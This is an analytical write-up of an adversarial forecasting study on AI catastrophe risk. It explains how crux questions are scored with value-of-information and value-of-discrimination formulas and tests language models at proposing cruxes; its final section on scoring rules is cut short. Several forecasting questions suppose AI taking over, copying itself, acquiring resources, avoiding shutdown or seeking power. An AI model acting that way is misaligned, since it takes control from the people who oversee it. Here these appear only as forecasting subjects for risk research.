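The figures also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the definition was too narrow. He thought it captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. In the typical takeover he imagines, the economy grows enormously and whoever is in power keeps some humans alive. Humanity loses control of its future, but neither output nor population collapses.

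Josh Rosenberg, the study's first author, replied that several leading people on the concerned side had agreed to the definition. His team had first wanted a broader one, but could not write satisfactory resolution criteria for ideas such as an "unrecoverable dystopia". He also pointed to a second question, about whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant put the probability at 32 per cent and the median skeptic at 1 per cent.

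Rosenberg's answer shows that the gap doesn't depend on whether a few survivors remain, but it doesn't address the main part of Greenblatt's objection, which concerned a takeover in which most people live. At least one participant had drawn the same distinction when lowering a forecast, so part of the recorded fall came from participants reclassifying a danger rather than judging it less likely. Rosenberg accepted that future studies need a better question about AI control of resources and power.

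### Whether the two sides understood each other

The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The simplest was that the two sides had not engaged enough to understand each other, as critics of the tournament had suspected.

At the end of the study, participants named the three best arguments on each side. The researchers then compared each group's account of its own case with the other group's account of it. The two accounts of the skeptical case were similar. Both included the points that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the argument for danger rests more on theory than on evidence. The accounts of the concerned case also overlapped, and included rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and developers' incentives to be careless.

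Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding, and that seems a fair description. But Alex Lawsen, one of the participants, noticed that the skeptics' summary omitted the first argument on the concerned group's own list, which was that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. This argument mirrors the skeptics' leading one, since each side thinks the other's expected outcome requires more unlikely events. A skeptic who missed it could list most of the opposing arguments and still not see why the concerned group started from such a high estimate of the risk.

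The researchers themselves also judged how similar the summaries were. They did not ask participants during the study whether the other group understood them, but some volunteered that it did not. Seven skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. A summary that the other side had agreed to sign would have been a stricter test.

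### Whether they expected different things by 2030

People may disagree about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 because they expect different things to happen much sooner. Suppose two people agree that an AI able to improve its own code would be extremely dangerous, but only one expects it by 2030. If both assume it will exist by then, their forecasts of catastrophe should be close. The researchers could look for this pattern in the participants' conditional forecasts.

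The median concerned participant gave an 80 per cent chance that the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the median skeptic gave 10 per cent. But knowing whether this would happen would not have changed either group's median forecast of catastrophe.

One of the best cruxes was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 per cent chance and the median skeptic 1 per cent. Their forecasts of catastrophe would stay far apart whatever the evaluators found:

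| Finding by the end of 2030 | Concerned median for catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptic median for catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has these capabilities | 25% | 1% |
| No such finding | 22.78% | 0.10% |

By the researchers' measure, resolving this crux would be expected to remove only about 5 per cent of the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents.

The two groups also wanted different information. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the skeptics from new lethal technologies or real cases of AI seeking power.

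The researchers suggest several reasons why they found no stronger crux. The year 2030 is still seventy years before 2100, and better questions may exist that nobody proposed. Participants may also have pictured different events for the same question. If asked to assume that an AI had resisted being shut down, a worried person might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might imagine a harmless case that only technically met the criteria.

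Arithmetic also limits how much a skeptic can expect to raise their forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising it to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent. They must expect most answers to change their forecast very little.

The study is good evidence that none of the questions tested explains much of the disagreement by itself. It provides less evidence about combinations of questions, because the researchers did not ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together, and such events are probably related.

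### Whether they expected a different long-term future

The two groups agreed more closely when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. The researchers had added a survey on the long-term effects of AI after a participant suggested it. The bad outcomes in this survey included extinction, a halving of the world's population and a severe fall in human wellbeing.

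Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant gave a 40 per cent chance that at least one of these would happen, and the median skeptic gave 30 per cent. They differed much more about when:

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

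Each figure is a separate median, so the columns do not have to add up to 100 per cent.

The groups also agreed that very capable AI is likely this century. The median skeptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

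The skeptics expected such a long delay for several reasons. Some important tasks might still need people, and physical skills might develop more slowly than mental ones. AI might run out of useful training data. Society might also decide against using powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median skeptic gave a 20.4 per cent chance that such AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, against 4 per cent for the median concerned participant.

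This is useful evidence that the sides differ about timing as well as danger, but the 40 and 30 per cent figures make them look closer than they are, because the combined question covers both extinction and less extreme outcomes. On the narrower question of AI intentionally causing human extinction by 2100, the medians were 12 per cent and, for the skeptics, 0.02 per cent. The skeptics gave all the extinction scenarios such low probabilities that most of their 7.6 per cent before 2100 must be for outcomes that humanity would survive.

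No one can verify a forecast about the year 3023 in time to use it. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most research on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years, and many participants stressed how uncertain their long-term forecasts were. The survey also didn't compare answers about these outcomes from before and after the discussions, so it can't show that talking to opponents produced the agreement.

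Greenblatt also criticised the question about displacement, asking whether it would include people who choose to follow AI advisers that serve their interests, or humans who gradually turn themselves into artificial intelligences. Rosenberg agreed that the question was "highly imperfect" and ambiguous in such cases, but he still thought that a gap of 405 years showed a major difference in how the groups expect the future to unfold. He is probably right, since most of the skeptics' reasons for expecting a later date have nothing to do with these ambiguities, though the exact dates deserve little weight.

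The researchers asked participants how likely it was that economic growth would exceed 15 per cent in at least one year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43 per cent chance and the median skeptic 2 per cent. Within each group, people disagreed about whether such growth would make catastrophe more or less likely. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

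Some skeptics were concerned about AI risk despite their low forecasts. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity. The two sides may therefore be closer on what governments should do than on the probabilities, although the study did not set out to test this.

### Whether they had different worldviews

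The last explanation was that the dispute about AI came from broader differences in how people think about the future. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the history of other species, in which more intelligent newcomers, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent animals to extinction, including large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptics wanted real examples.

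Some of the conditional forecasts fit this account. The researchers asked what would happen if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. The median concerned participant would then cut their forecast of catastrophe to 6 per cent, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change theirs. One explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". Each group would learn more if people like themselves changed their minds than if people like their opponents did.

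David Mathers, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament, thought it was too early to call the difference over theoretical arguments a worldview. The concerned participants might trust long arguments on most subjects, or only when the conclusion is that AI is dangerous, which would look more like special pleading. Ted Sanders, one of the two experts in the skeptic group, suggested a more innocent explanation. No technology has ever caused human extinction, so a skeptic can point to the historical record. Anyone who predicts a break with that record has to explain why it will happen, and the explanation will usually have several steps.

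Mathers found this plausible but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them. The study can't settle the matter because it covered only one subject. The Forecasting Research Institute lists two open questions: whether the same people would differ in this way in other debates, and whether trust in theoretical arguments is associated with forecasting accuracy.

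Personality may also have contributed to the disagreement. The skeptics were more likely to meet deadlines and kept in closer touch by email. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants would score higher on openness to experience. The institute presents these as ideas for future research, and without personality tests, these ideas do little to explain why the two groups disagreed.

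### Did the format fail?

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to find out why the sides disagreed and which evidence might change their minds. They were not trying to make the sides agree, so these forecasts do not show that adversarial collaboration fails for questions about AI. The researchers made some progress in explaining the disagreement, but the institute had hoped to find cruxes that would reduce it more than the ones it found.

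In other fields, too, adversaries often keep their views. When Isch and colleagues asked scholars whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

Those scholars also had new data to respond to, while the participants in the 2023 study mostly did not. The participants exchanged arguments and chose questions, but most of the answers will not be known until 2030. This is like asking adversaries in an experiment whether they have changed their minds after they have designed the test but before they have run it. Participants could still notice mistakes in their reasoning and change their views, but those who already knew the main arguments had little reason to change them much.

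Commenters on the institute's summary also disagreed about whether the skeptics' firmness counts against the concerned group's arguments. Mathers thought it did. He wrote that if careful people with good forecasting records spend many hours on a complicated argument and still find it unconvincing, its supporters should trust it less. He also thought AI safety researchers had more at stake personally, because their work would be enormously important if they were right.

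Lawsen objected that the researchers had chosen these skeptics because they already disagreed. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and several concerned participants had records at least as good. Sanders agreed about the selection but thought the result was still somewhat informative, because closer study could have exposed flaws in the skeptics' early thinking and raised their forecasts by a few points.

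Mathers then pointed out that the 2022 superforecasters had hardly changed their forecasts either, though they had not been chosen for their skepticism. This strengthens his argument, but the two studies' participants overlapped, since the skeptics came from the tournament. Together, the studies suggest that more discussion of the usual arguments does little to change superforecasters' minds, but they do not show whose forecast is better. The concerned participants had also listened to careful opponents for eight weeks, and most of those who gave a reason for changing their forecasts had been watching the news.

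The study can't show whether another format would have worked better, because no similar group read the same material alone, held an ordinary debate or took part in a different kind of discussion. The tournament is the closest comparison, but it differed in size, participants and subject matter. If a sponsor wants to know whether adversarial collaboration is worth the money, at least one future study should include a comparison group.

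### The sample, the hours and the funder

With 11 people in each group, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, and one person near the middle can change it. The fall from 25 to 20 per cent is therefore weak evidence of a shift across the whole group. The researchers warn that the sample was too small to distinguish reliably between many of the crux questions.

The recruitment rules created much of the gap between the two groups. The researchers sought skeptics with forecasts below 1 per cent and concerned participants with forecasts above 10 per cent, which left out most people with views in between. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert's forecast of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's. At the start of the 2023 study, the two groups' medians differed by a factor of 250, although the 2023 question also included permanent collapse. The study is therefore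 weak evidence of how divided experts are in general.

Choosing people with opposed views is reasonable when the aim is to understand a disagreement, but it makes convergence less likely. The skeptics had already been through a long tournament on the same subject and finished it with estimates below 1 per cent. Anyone the tournament had persuaded to give a higher estimate was no longer eligible. An organiser who wants to measure persuasion should also recruit people near the middle, or choose at random from each camp.

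The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Some of the difference came from the skeptics' extra reading and expert sessions, but they also chose to spend longer on their forecasts. This extra work helps answer the complaint that superforecasters had not studied the case for AI risk. It is less clear how well the concerned participants had studied the skeptical case, because Rosenberg and colleagues describe no equivalent course of reading for them. They might have changed their forecasts more, or found better cruxes, if they had spent another 50 hours on the project.

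Open Philanthropy was unusually involved in the study for a funder. Its staff recommended or approved the concerned group's experts and suggested reading for the skeptics, and the organisation supplied a speaker for one of the expert sessions. Some of this was justified, because critics had complained that the tournament lacked people who could make the case for AI risk well. But a funder may choose the version of a view that it already finds most convincing. Greenblatt's objection shows that at least one well-informed person worried about AI did not recognise his main fear in the study's definition.

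The results do not suggest that the funder's involvement tilted the forecasts towards concern, since the concerned group was the one that lowered its forecasts. But perceived bias could do more damage in a dispute about China or export controls, where each camp already distrusts the other's funding. A sponsor of work on those topics should let the organiser choose the participants, and let people from each camp comment on the definitions before the first forecast.

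The Forecasting Research Institute has suggested trying fewer participants who work especially well together, with research teams to support them. It also asks whether people would make more progress if they met in person and worked together for longer. Both changes would raise the cost per participant, and a smaller group would make the median even more sensitive to one person's view. The changes make most sense for a project that aims to find better questions, because one good idea from one pair of opponents can be enough.

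## Finding and scoring the questions that divide the two sides

An organiser with a long list of possible cruxes can compare them using two measures from the 2023 study by Rosenberg and colleagues. The value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change their own forecast of the ultimate question. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer should shrink or widen the disagreement between two people. The organiser can calculate both in a spreadsheet from probabilities that participants can give in a few minutes.

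### Measuring what one person would learn

A crux can be uninformative because the person is already almost sure of the answer, or because neither answer would change their mind. VOI accounts for both by weighting the size of each possible change in belief by its probability.

The size of a change comes from the logarithmic scoring rule, under which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Suppose someone's forecast is p, and becomes r when they learn the answer to a crux. If r is now the right probability, the improvement in score they should expect from having updated is

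D(r, p) = r × log(r / p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r) / (1 − p))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new forecast from the old one. It is zero if the forecast stays the same. VOI is its average over the two possible answers, where U is the ultimate question and C is the crux:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

The study's report gives the example of an imaginary forecaster, Alice. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent, and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35 per cent. If AI does this, her forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28 per cent. If it does not, her forecast should fall to 15.7 per cent, which follows from the other three numbers: (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157.

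With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.00797 if AI shows these abilities and 0.00267 if it does not. Alice's VOI is therefore 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

That number means little without a comparison. The most informative question possible would be a crystal ball that told Alice whether the catastrophe will happen. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, explain that VOI also equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the ultimate question. A crystal ball would remove all of it, so the maximum is

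maximum VOI = −[p × log p + (1 − p) × log(1 − p)]

At 20 per cent this is 0.217, and Alice's question provides 2.08 per cent of it. That share is small, but it is about as good as those of the highest-ranked cruxes of the concerned participants in the 2023 study.

The maximum VOI depends heavily on a person's starting probability. It is 0.24 for someone at 25 per cent and only 0.0034 for someone at 0.1 per cent, who is already nearly certain. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also report each VOI as a share of the maximum. They chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent.

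The logarithm alone doesn't achieve this, because D is still almost nine times as large for the larger change (0.0015) as for the smaller one (0.00017). The order reverses only after dividing by each person's maximum, which gives 4.9 per cent for the smaller change and 0.8 per cent for the larger. Among the skeptics, the question about dangerous AI capabilities ranked eighth by median VOI but second by median share of the maximum, so an organiser should decide which figure to use before seeing the results.

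Even careful participants can give inconsistent forecasts. The researchers dropped 13 incoherent answers, about 2 per cent of the total. Software that immediately shows participants the fourth number their answers imply would let them correct these mistakes themselves.

### Measuring whether two people would move closer

VOD needs a measure of how far apart two people are. If one forecasts p and the other q, each can ask how much their score would improve if they adopted the other's forecast and the other turned out to be right. The two gains are D(q, p) and D(p, q). Added together, they simplify to

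disagreement = (p − q) × (logit p − logit q)

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). The measure is zero when the two agree. It also treats a given gap as more serious near 0 or 100 per cent, where a few points can separate "unlikely" from "almost impossible".

VOD is the present disagreement minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

VOD = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if C + (1 − w) × disagreement if not C]

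A positive result indicates a convergent crux, and a negative result a divergent one. The maximum is the whole of the present disagreement.

The weight w is a shared probability for the crux, so if the two people disagree about how likely it is, their estimates have to be combined. The study converts both probabilities to odds, takes the geometric mean (the square root of their product), and converts the result back to a probability. For example, 20 per cent is odds of 0.25 and 70 per cent is odds of 2.33. Their geometric mean is 0.76, or 43 per cent, close to the simple average of 45 per cent. The two methods differ more when one person thinks the event very unlikely. For forecasts of 1 and 25 per cent, the study's method gives 5.5 per cent, compared with a simple average of 13 per cent.

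### An example about export controls

Suppose two analysts, Asha and Bruno, disagree about whether China's capability lag will be under three months at the end of 2028. Asha gives this a 20 per cent chance and Bruno gives it 60. They are considering two cruxes that will resolve before then: whether Chinese production of AI chips will pass a set threshold, and whether Washington will tighten its export controls.

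Asha puts the chance that chip output will pass the threshold at 20 per cent, and Bruno puts it at 70 per cent. Both put the chance of tighter controls at 40 per cent. These numbers are invented.

| What they learn | Asha's forecast | Bruno's forecast | Gap in points | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 60% | 40 | 0.31 |
| Chip output passes the threshold | 50% | 70% | 20 | 0.07 |
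| Chip output stays below it | 12.5% | 36.7% | 24 | 0.15 |
| Washington tightens the controls | 10% | 75% | 65 | 0.93 |
| Washington does not tighten them | 26.7% | 50% | 23 | 0.10 |

For chip output, the shared probability is 43 per cent and the expected disagreement falls to about 0.12. The VOD is therefore about +0.20, or 63 per cent of the maximum. Much of the analysts' dispute about the lag comes from their different forecasts of Chinese chip output, and they agree on what each outcome would imply. Either answer will therefore bring them closer together.

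For tighter controls, the expected disagreement is 0.4 × 0.93 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.43, so the VOD is about −0.12. Asha believes that tighter controls would deprive Chinese developers of computing power, while Bruno believes they would push China to build a better chip industry of its own. If Washington tightens the controls, each will become more confident in their original view, and the gap will grow to 65 points. Their forecasts would not show which of them is right about the effect of the controls, since other events could lead Washington to tighten the controls.

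The average gap would stay at 40 percentage points (0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 23.3). VOD is negative because the logarithmic measure gives extra weight to the very large gap that would follow tighter controls. Reporting only the score would hide this, so it is better to publish the forecasts too.

If two people give a crux the same probability, its VOD can't be positive, whatever their conditional forecasts are. Each person's conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability they give the crux, must average to their current forecast. When both people use the same weights, the average gap between them in percentage points can't shrink. To find convergent cruxes, an organiser should therefore start with events that one side expects and the other doesn't, though the 2023 study's question about mandatory AI testing showed that this difference is not enough by itself.

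A divergent crux can still be worth including. The question about tighter controls provides 4.5 per cent of Asha's maximum VOI and 4.8 per cent of Bruno's, so both would learn something from it. They would also see where they disagree about cause and effect, and could then examine that disagreement with other evidence.

### How the 2023 cruxes ranked

The table shows the five highest-ranked questions for each group in the 2023 study, in order of median VOI. It leaves out a question about very fast economic growth by 2070, which ranked first for the concerned group, because all the others resolve by 2030.

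| Rank | Concerned group | Share of maximum | Skeptics | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% |
| 2 | Major powers declare war on each other | 2.04% | Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% |
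| 3 | An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | AI autonomously influences a democratic election | 0.03% |
| 4 | The same question, in its ten-minute version | 1.74% | Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 0.04% |
| 5 | Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | An international AI safety body includes the United States and China | 0.03% |

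The evaluator question was the best convergent crux. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, and this question would remove the most disagreement for 49 of them. They illustrate it with a pair near the middle, a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.20 per cent and Yael put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators find these capabilities, Blake's estimate will rise to 0.22 per cent and Yael's to 30.5 per cent, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael's estimate will fall to 19.4 per cent and Blake's will hardly change, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points. With a shared probability of 22 per cent that evaluators will find the capabilities, the report gives an expected gap of 21.5 points, about 5 per cent smaller than the present one.

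That figure mixes two scales, because the report takes a 5 per cent reduction in the logarithmic measure and applies it to the gap in percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7 points. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion, but it would be larger for a crux with more extreme forecasts.

Most of the expected convergence comes from Yael becoming less worried after years without such a finding. Other pairs would respond differently, and a few would move further apart. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would be reassuring, because it would show that evaluators could detect dangerous capabilities in time.

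The most divergent crux was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. In the report's example, Riley gave catastrophe a 30 per cent chance and would lower that to 15 if the researchers halved their estimates, or raise it to about 34 if they did not. Claire put the chance at 0.0000001 per cent and would not change her forecast either way. By the report's calculation, the expected gap between them widens from 30 to 33 points.

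The reason is partly how the two people's probabilities are combined. Riley thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the researchers will change their minds, and using that probability, the average gap would stay at 30. Claire puts the chance at 1 per cent, which lowers the shared probability to about 5 per cent and makes a wider gap look more likely. Her estimate therefore affects the score even though she considers the event irrelevant. When a result depends on a choice like this, the organiser should also calculate it with each person's own probability.

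The small sample makes much of this ranking uncertain, though the rankings of the concerned group's top questions were more robust than most. Conditional forecasts can also be unstable. The researchers asked twice about two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median forecast was a 37 per cent chance of catastrophe if such events happened. After about an hour, it was 17 per cent. A short forecast is good enough to remove weak questions from a long list, but an organiser should ask again before relying on a precise score.

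### What the geopolitical questions can tell us

War between major powers ranked third of 37 questions for the concerned group, counting the growth question. The question was whether at least two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia would be in a declared war lasting at least a year by January 2030. The median concerned participant gave this an 11.5 per cent chance and would raise their forecast of catastrophe to 40 per cent if it happened. The median skeptic gave it a 2 per cent chance, and the question ranked twelfth for that group.

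The wording would exclude a short or undeclared conflict between the United States and China, even though countries often fight without declaring war. An organiser who cares about such a conflict would need a different question.

Two other geopolitical questions, "Non-democracy AI" and "Taiwan-China", ranked much lower for the concerned group, at 23rd and 27th. The median skeptic would have learned essentially nothing from either. Both groups thought the Taiwan event fairly likely (30 per cent for the concerned group and 25 per cent for the skeptics), so the question's low rank does not mean they dismissed the event.

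VOI has to be calculated for each person before taking a median, so the published medians for the Taiwan question are easy to misread. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe is 22 per cent if the event happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. Putting these figures into the formula gives a VOI of about 0.005, roughly forty times the median VOI that Rosenberg and colleagues report, because the two medians come from different people and together don't describe anyone's actual views.

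These ranks are also of very little use for strategy, because VOI depends on the ultimate question. Someone could believe that a crisis over Taiwan would cut off most of the world's advanced chips and completely change the competition between the United States and China, but have almost no effect on the chance of extinction. If the ultimate question were about China's capability lag in 2028, a question about the same crisis might rank first. An organiser of a strategy project can reuse the wording of these questions but has to collect new forecasts and recalculate the ranking.

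The question about a body that would include the United States and China ranked fifth for the skeptics and 20th for the concerned group as a clue to extinction risk. But it could be among the most informative questions for both sides in a dispute about whether the two countries are racing.

### Combining questions in a conditional tree

VOI and VOD score one crux at a time, but real events occur in combination. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees project addresses this by using AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that is as informative as possible about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues also considered cruxes experts had proposed for that project.

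In a conditional tree, each answer leads to a new branch, and forecasters answer the next question on the assumption that everything earlier on that branch has happened. Asha's views on chips and controls could form a small tree. Suppose she thinks that tighter controls are equally likely whatever happens to Chinese chip output:

| Chinese chip output | US export controls | Chance of this combination | Chance of a lag under three months |
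|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the threshold | Not tightened | 12% | 63% |
| Passes the threshold | Tightened | 8% | 30% |
| Stays below it | Not tightened | 48% | 17.5% |
| Stays below it | Tightened | 32% | 5% |

These invented numbers are consistent with all of Asha's earlier forecasts. Neither answer alone would take her above 50 per cent, but if chip output passes the threshold and Washington does not tighten the controls, she will move to 63 per cent, slightly above Bruno's present forecast. Scoring the two cruxes separately would not have shown this possibility.

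A tree of ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible combinations of answers, far more than anyone can consider carefully. The organiser can save effort by choosing a different next question for each branch and stopping where further answers would make little difference. Asha, for example, might want to know about Chinese access to foreign data centres only if domestic chip output stays low.

The forecasts at the ends of the branches are also the least reliable. They concern unlikely combinations of events that participants may never have thought about, and most can never be checked because only one combination will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues note that there is little evidence on whether people forecast accurately even with a single condition. Two or three levels are probably enough for a first project.

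### Asking language models for cruxes

Participants and researchers in the 2023 study spent weeks thinking of possible cruxes. A language model can produce a hundred in minutes, but recent tests suggest that most will not be very informative.

Dai and colleagues tested eight models on 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a crux that should resolve within a given 30-day period. A separate model then searched the news for the answer and its date. The researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before and after that moment and measured the change with the divergence formula. A crux that could not be resolved scored zero.

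The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for choosing a moment at random and 0.129 for choosing the best moment with hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Alice's crux would be worth about 0.015 bits, although one person's expectations about 2030 are not really comparable to a market price over two days.

The models' scores rose with their general capability, so newer systems may do better. The researchers left out the latest models because the test used past events, and those models might already have known the outcomes. They also could not be sure that the crux caused a price to move, since other news may have arrived on the same day. Because only one answer to each question ever comes true, the test measures the average quality of a model's cruxes and can't give the value of information of any single question.

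The most useful lesson for an organiser is that a question's wording can determine whether it resolves before or after forecasters have reacted to the news. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's proposed question was whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by 0.002 bits, because traders had already reacted. Similarly, a crux about export controls might resolve when the US government announces a rule or when the rule takes effect, by which time most participants will already have changed their forecasts.

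*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict where their own forecasts would disagree. The study involved no human forecasters. It defined a crux as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts took different sides, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion.

The researchers used 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. They generated nine forecasts for each game and about 30 for each event. A model first predicted the cruxes, the questions on which the forecasts would differ, without seeing the forecasts. Another procedure then compared the forecasts in pairs and extracted the actual cruxes. The researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each list, mixed them and grouped those that meant the same thing.

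The predicted cruxes were mostly about different things from the ones that divided the forecasts. For the basketball games, only 13.4 per cent of the groups contained cruxes from both lists, compared with 39.2 per cent when the researchers kept the groups but shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from. For the Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9 per cent before shuffling and 70.9 per cent after. Reading a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many of the cruxes in the basketball games.

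The test has important limits. Small models wrote most of the forecasts. In the Metaculus part, the forecasts drew on web searches, but the model making the predictions saw only the question. This difference in information can't explain the basketball result, where the model had all the same scouting reports. Reber and colleagues also counted every crux equally, so some of the missed ones may have mattered very little. Nobody has yet repeated the test with cruxes weighted by VOI.

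Organisers should collect written forecasts from both sides before using a model to look for cruxes, so that the model can compare what people have actually argued. The project on minority faces worked similarly, with models that started from the two camps' published claims. Participants should still review the list and add their own ideas, and the organiser should score every candidate with the same VOI and VOD formulas, whether a person or a model proposed it.

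### Mapping arguments by machine

Language models can also help before anyone has agreed to take part. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI. The models broke each argument into its premises and sorted these into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. They then compared opposing arguments, including those of people who had never spoken to each other.

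The models compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and classified 82 per cent as having incompatible conclusions. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal claims, such as how quickly AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures, and rarely about current facts. The share of incompatible pairs was 37 per cent for arguments about employment and 26 per cent for those about human relationships, where definitions and values played a larger part.

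The method also separates root disagreements from those that would disappear if the root were settled. This could save time in a dispute about export controls. If two experts disagree about the capability lag only because they expect different levels of chip production, the organiser can start with chip production.

Koçak and colleagues' method shows which kinds of claims divide people, but it does not provide the probabilities needed for VOI or VOD. A podcast guest may talk at length about regulation without saying whether a new law would change their forecast. Koçak and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the method gives observers much of the same map of a disagreement as an adversarial collaboration, without months of work by the people involved.

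The models may also misrepresent what speakers think. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the models had inferred. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers, but the speakers did not check them. In a collaboration, each participant can correct the map of their argument before the organiser uses it to choose questions.

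## Checking the forecasts against events

Most of the 2023 cruxes resolve in 2030, seven years after participants made their forecasts. By then the organiser's staff may have left and the funder may have lost interest. Someone has to arrange the checking before publication, while both sides still want to be judged on their forecasts.

### Criteria, judges and a date for the results

Small differences in wording can decide how a question resolves. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, some questions have a deadline of 1 January 2030, others have 31 December 2030, and many just say "by 2030". A US law on AI testing adopted in June 2030 would count under one reading of "by 2030" but not the other. The skeptics' top-ranked question also appears in two versions, one about extinction caused by AI and the other about "AI X-risk", which many people take to include a permanent collapse.

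The researchers chose judges in several ways. For the in-depth question on US regulation, a panel of experienced forecasters, half of them recommended by each camp, would settle unclear cases. For the question on a theoretical solution to alignment, only the concerned camp would choose the experts. An AI system would count as the cause of a deadly event only if more than 80 per cent of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agreed.

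The first arrangement is best for a policy dispute because the losing side will have helped to choose the judges. A panel drawn from the funder's staff would be hard to defend in an argument about export controls. The 80 per cent rule also favours "no", since that is the result when the panel is divided.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. This is even simpler to check, but it depends on his willingness to answer. Data sources can also disappear, so the 2023 question on very fast economic growth is to be settled by World Bank figures, or by a panel of experts if the bank no longer publishes them.

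When publishing the forecasts, the organiser should also publish a date for reporting the results. If the questions resolve at the end of 2028, the organiser might promise a report by 31 March 2029 and set aside the money for it at the start. The promise should cover every question, including those the judge could not resolve. Otherwise the organiser can leave out questions whose results embarrassed someone.

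### Scoring a probability

Two scoring rules are common. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The log score, which also underlies VOI, is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and its best possible value is zero.

Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line. Someone who believes the probability is q but states p expects a score of

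q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest when p equals q.

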